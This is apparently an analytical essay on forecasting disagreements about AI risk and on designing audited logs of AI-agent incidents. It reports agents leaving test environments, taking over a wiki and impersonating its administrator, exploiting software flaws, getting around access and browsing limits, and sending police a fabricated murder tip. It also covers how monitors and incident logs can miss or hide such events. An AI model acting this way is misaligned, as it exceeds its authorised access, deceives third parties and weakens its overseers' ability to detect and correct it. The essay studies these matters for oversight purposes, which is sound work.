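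The two groups' forecasts changed little. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

The institute asked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift each side's estimate as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried side would be somewhat reassured if AI kept improving for years and nobody found these abilities.

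Even this question would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or about one percentage point out of 20. The imaginary log above would close a smaller share. On average, it would close 0.3 points of the 79 using the worried camp's forecast of the incident, or 2.6 points using the sceptics' forecast.

One reason for the small effect is that the two sides wanted to know different things. The worried participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems trying to gain power. Another reason is that the two sides disagreed partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years was 30%, not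 far from the worried side's 40%. They can learn little from events before 2030 about which century the harm would come in.

The question about METR remains open until 2030, and parts of the condition now look closer to being met. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some impersonated its administrator. But getting out of a test environment falls short of copying oneself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. METR has also begun to assess the risk of rogue agents inside companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly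 to the models' limited capabilities, so they would presumably not have said that the condition had been met.

Somebody who wanted to claim that the condition had been met could exploit its wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the condition requires only an AI system that starts new copies when somebody switches one off, or one that can break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second was much harder and would take a team of engineers. If METR announced that an AI system had the first ability, the two camps could end up arguing about what the condition means instead of about AI.

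*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports the same experiment in a journal. There does not seem to have been a second round in which the same 22 people were asked whether the incidents of 2026 had changed their estimates.

### How people read the October 2026 reports

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives examples of Claude models doing things they should not have done. They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins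 it had reported in July and September.

The sensitive form was a Philadelphia police page for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted on 18 July. The model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The tip was marked as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

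Writers stressed different parts of the story. Moon's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026), stressed what the agents had attempted, whereas Anthropic stressed how little damage they had done. Novaknown's headline, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), suggests disobedience. Bot Mutiny quoted Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", which suggests that somebody wrote the instructions carelessly.

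People had already disagreed in a similar way over the earlier break-ins, which happened in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. "The cause was not a model deciding to break out," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. It later retreated from that letter, which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the company could have handled the matter better.

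The split resembles the one Plous found over nuclear breakdowns, where supporters noticed that the safeguards had held and opponents noticed that something had failed. Both sides start from the same facts about the break-ins. One side thinks a model can still be safe if it attacks a real company after its operators have told it that the network is a simulation, while the other thinks a safe model would detect that the network is real and stop. The police tip fits the pattern less well, because a spam filter happened to contain it, rather than a safeguard designed for AI.

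METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed a claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), not these incidents. The claim, published in August, was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Readers who are worried about AI risk can therefore cite the review's reasons, while those who are not can cite its conclusion. They may even agree about 2026, since a risk that is low because models are weak could rise as the models improve.

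Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has worried about AI for years, did not follow Plous's pattern. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* states both parts of METR's finding, that the method was questionable and that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the August report, which admits several mistakes in training and monitoring, a "moderately positive update" because the mistakes were no worse than expected. This is ordinary updating, since someone who expects ten serious mistakes and reads about five should become less worried, even if each one sounds alarming.

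A few commentators cannot show how common either reaction is. They chose what to read and write about, and some wrote headlines meant to attract readers. Also, no one can check whether most of them changed their minds, because they had not written down beforehand what they expected Anthropic to find. Of these problems, the missing predictions are the easiest for a planned test to correct.

### Writing down predictions and definitions

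Suppose two camps want to settle how often one company's agents use outside computer systems without permission. The worried camp thinks it happens in one run in 10,000, and the unworried camp thinks one in a million. The company expects two million runs over the next six months, so the worried camp expects about 200 incidents and the unworried camp about two.

Each camp should publish its forecast before the period starts, and say how far different results would change its view. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows what such a statement could look like. After METR's staff assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson listed each change of mind separately, so readers can dispute them one by one. Davidson took the assessment as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, a moderate reason to expect runaway acceleration afterwards, and only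 a minor reason to think that a shortage of computing power would not slow things down. But Davidson wrote the list after reading the assessment, so critics have no earlier forecast to compare it with.

Forecasting takes time, judging by the median sceptic's 80 hours, and it can embarrass people who get it wrong. A camp can protect itself by predicting "between one and 10,000 incidents", which will almost certainly be right. To discourage this, the camps can agree to divide the possible results into ranges, with each camp spreading 100% among them. When the result comes in, they compare the probability each gave to the range that came true. A camp that committed itself to the right range may have given it 60%, compared with perhaps 5% from a camp that spread its forecast thinly. A camp's other members can still disown its forecasters, so the forecasters should be people whose views the camp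 already cites.

It is harder to agree on what counts as an incident than to agree on the forecast. Sidhu and colleagues list unsolved problems that include where an incident ends and a near miss begins, and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, which could be one incident or four. The false murder tip entered police records but misled nobody, so it would be a near miss under a definition that requires real harm and an incident under one that counts any unauthorised act.

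Defining an incident by its cause would also prejudge the dispute. The OECD's automated log counts the test break-ins as an incident, and its software describes them as a malfunction due to misconfiguration (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026). If a company could exclude anything its staff blamed on misconfiguration, it could empty the log. It is safer to record what the agent did and put the explanation in a separate column. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly places incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and one for how deceptive it was.

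The camps could test the wording of their definition on past cases. Each would classify the same 20 events without seeing the other's answers, and together they would rewrite the definition wherever they differed. The answers must be independent to show how often two reviewers would agree. Kumar and colleagues do not report this for the Agent Incident Registry, because the second person who checked every record could see the first person's labels. The exercise might take a few days. It will not cover kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the camps also need to name someone to decide those cases.

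### Measuring use and auditing the log

Exposure can change the answer more than anything else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did in each run. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems, or one for every 120 million transcripts. In AISI's test the rate was about one run in five. Both figures are correct, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and few of those can have involved a task like AISI's. In the example dispute, the company should count only runs in which the agent could have reached an outside system.

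Companies treat figures for how much their agents work as commercially sensitive, so they have a reason not to publish them. They can also manipulate the figures. If a company splits each long task into 20 short runs, the incident rate per run falls by 95% even though the agents behave as before. Counting hours of agent work with internet access would prevent that, but the company could still add hours of trivial work. The camps should therefore specify which kinds of task count.

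Next, somebody has to estimate how many incidents the log misses, because searches can be incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff noticed them only while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which the company might never have found without a request from outside.

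One way to audit a log is to read a random sample of transcripts by hand. If the worried camp is right that one run in 10,000 contains an incident, a sample of 50,000 should contain about five, and if the unworried camp is right, it should almost certainly contain none. Reading the sample at five minutes per transcript would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years' work for one person. Using an AI model is much cheaper, and Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts. But a critic could object that Claude might overlook the same things when reviewing that it overlooked while acting.

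A cheaper audit is to plant fake incidents among the real transcripts, as a regulator could plant known cases among its reviewers' files. Suppose the monitors catch 75 out of 100 planted incidents, and the log records 20 real ones in the two million runs. Without the audit, the worried camp could keep its forecast of 200 by saying that the log had missed 90% of the cases. With the audit, the best estimate is about 27 incidents, or one in 75,000 runs. The worried camp's forecast was about seven times that estimate, and the unworried camp's was about one-thirteenth of it.

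The company could cheat by planting obvious cases or telling the monitoring staff when to expect them. An outsider should therefore write the planted cases, model them on real incidents and choose when to insert them. Even then, they only measure how well monitors spot behaviour somebody has thought of, so a smaller random sample is still worth reading.

Auditors can do none of this if the company has not kept the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an agent did, documents about how the system works and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, which can show whether it misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. Company records may contain users' private information, so keeping them longer increases the privacy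 risk to people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

### Choosing reviewers and a closing date

The people best placed to read the disputed cases may not be acceptable to both sides. METR's staff have the skills and, increasingly, the access, and Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators such as METR access like that of its employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit a client.

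METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic says. Besides the criticism in October, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Gyges's point about authority still stands, though. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers who trust METR can accept the summary, but others have little to check.

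A test could borrow a method from commercial arbitration. Each camp names one reviewer, and those two choose a third. All three see the unredacted cases under a confidentiality agreement, classify them separately and publish how often they disagreed. The company gives up its veto and may remove only specific details that the critical camp's reviewer confirms are irrelevant to the count. This would be expensive, and a company might reasonably fear leaks. A camp could also nominate someone it expects to reject later, so both camps should sign a statement accepting the panel before the first case arrives.

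Finally, the test needs a closing date. Without one, either side can stop counting when the total suits it or ask for another year when it doesn't. But a fixed date gives companies a reason to disclose incidents late. Anthropic found the false murder tip 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown, and disclosed it 11 days after that. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of the wiki for many months before the public did. The camps should therefore count incidents by the date they happened and wait perhaps six months after the closing date before making the final count.

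The wait could make the result out of date, because AI companies replace their models quickly. A test that covered January to June 2027 and closed in December might describe agents that nobody was still using. The camps could say in advance whether they would apply the result to the next model, or they could agree to repeat the planted cases and the random sample on it. Otherwise, the losing camp can object that the test was about an old model.
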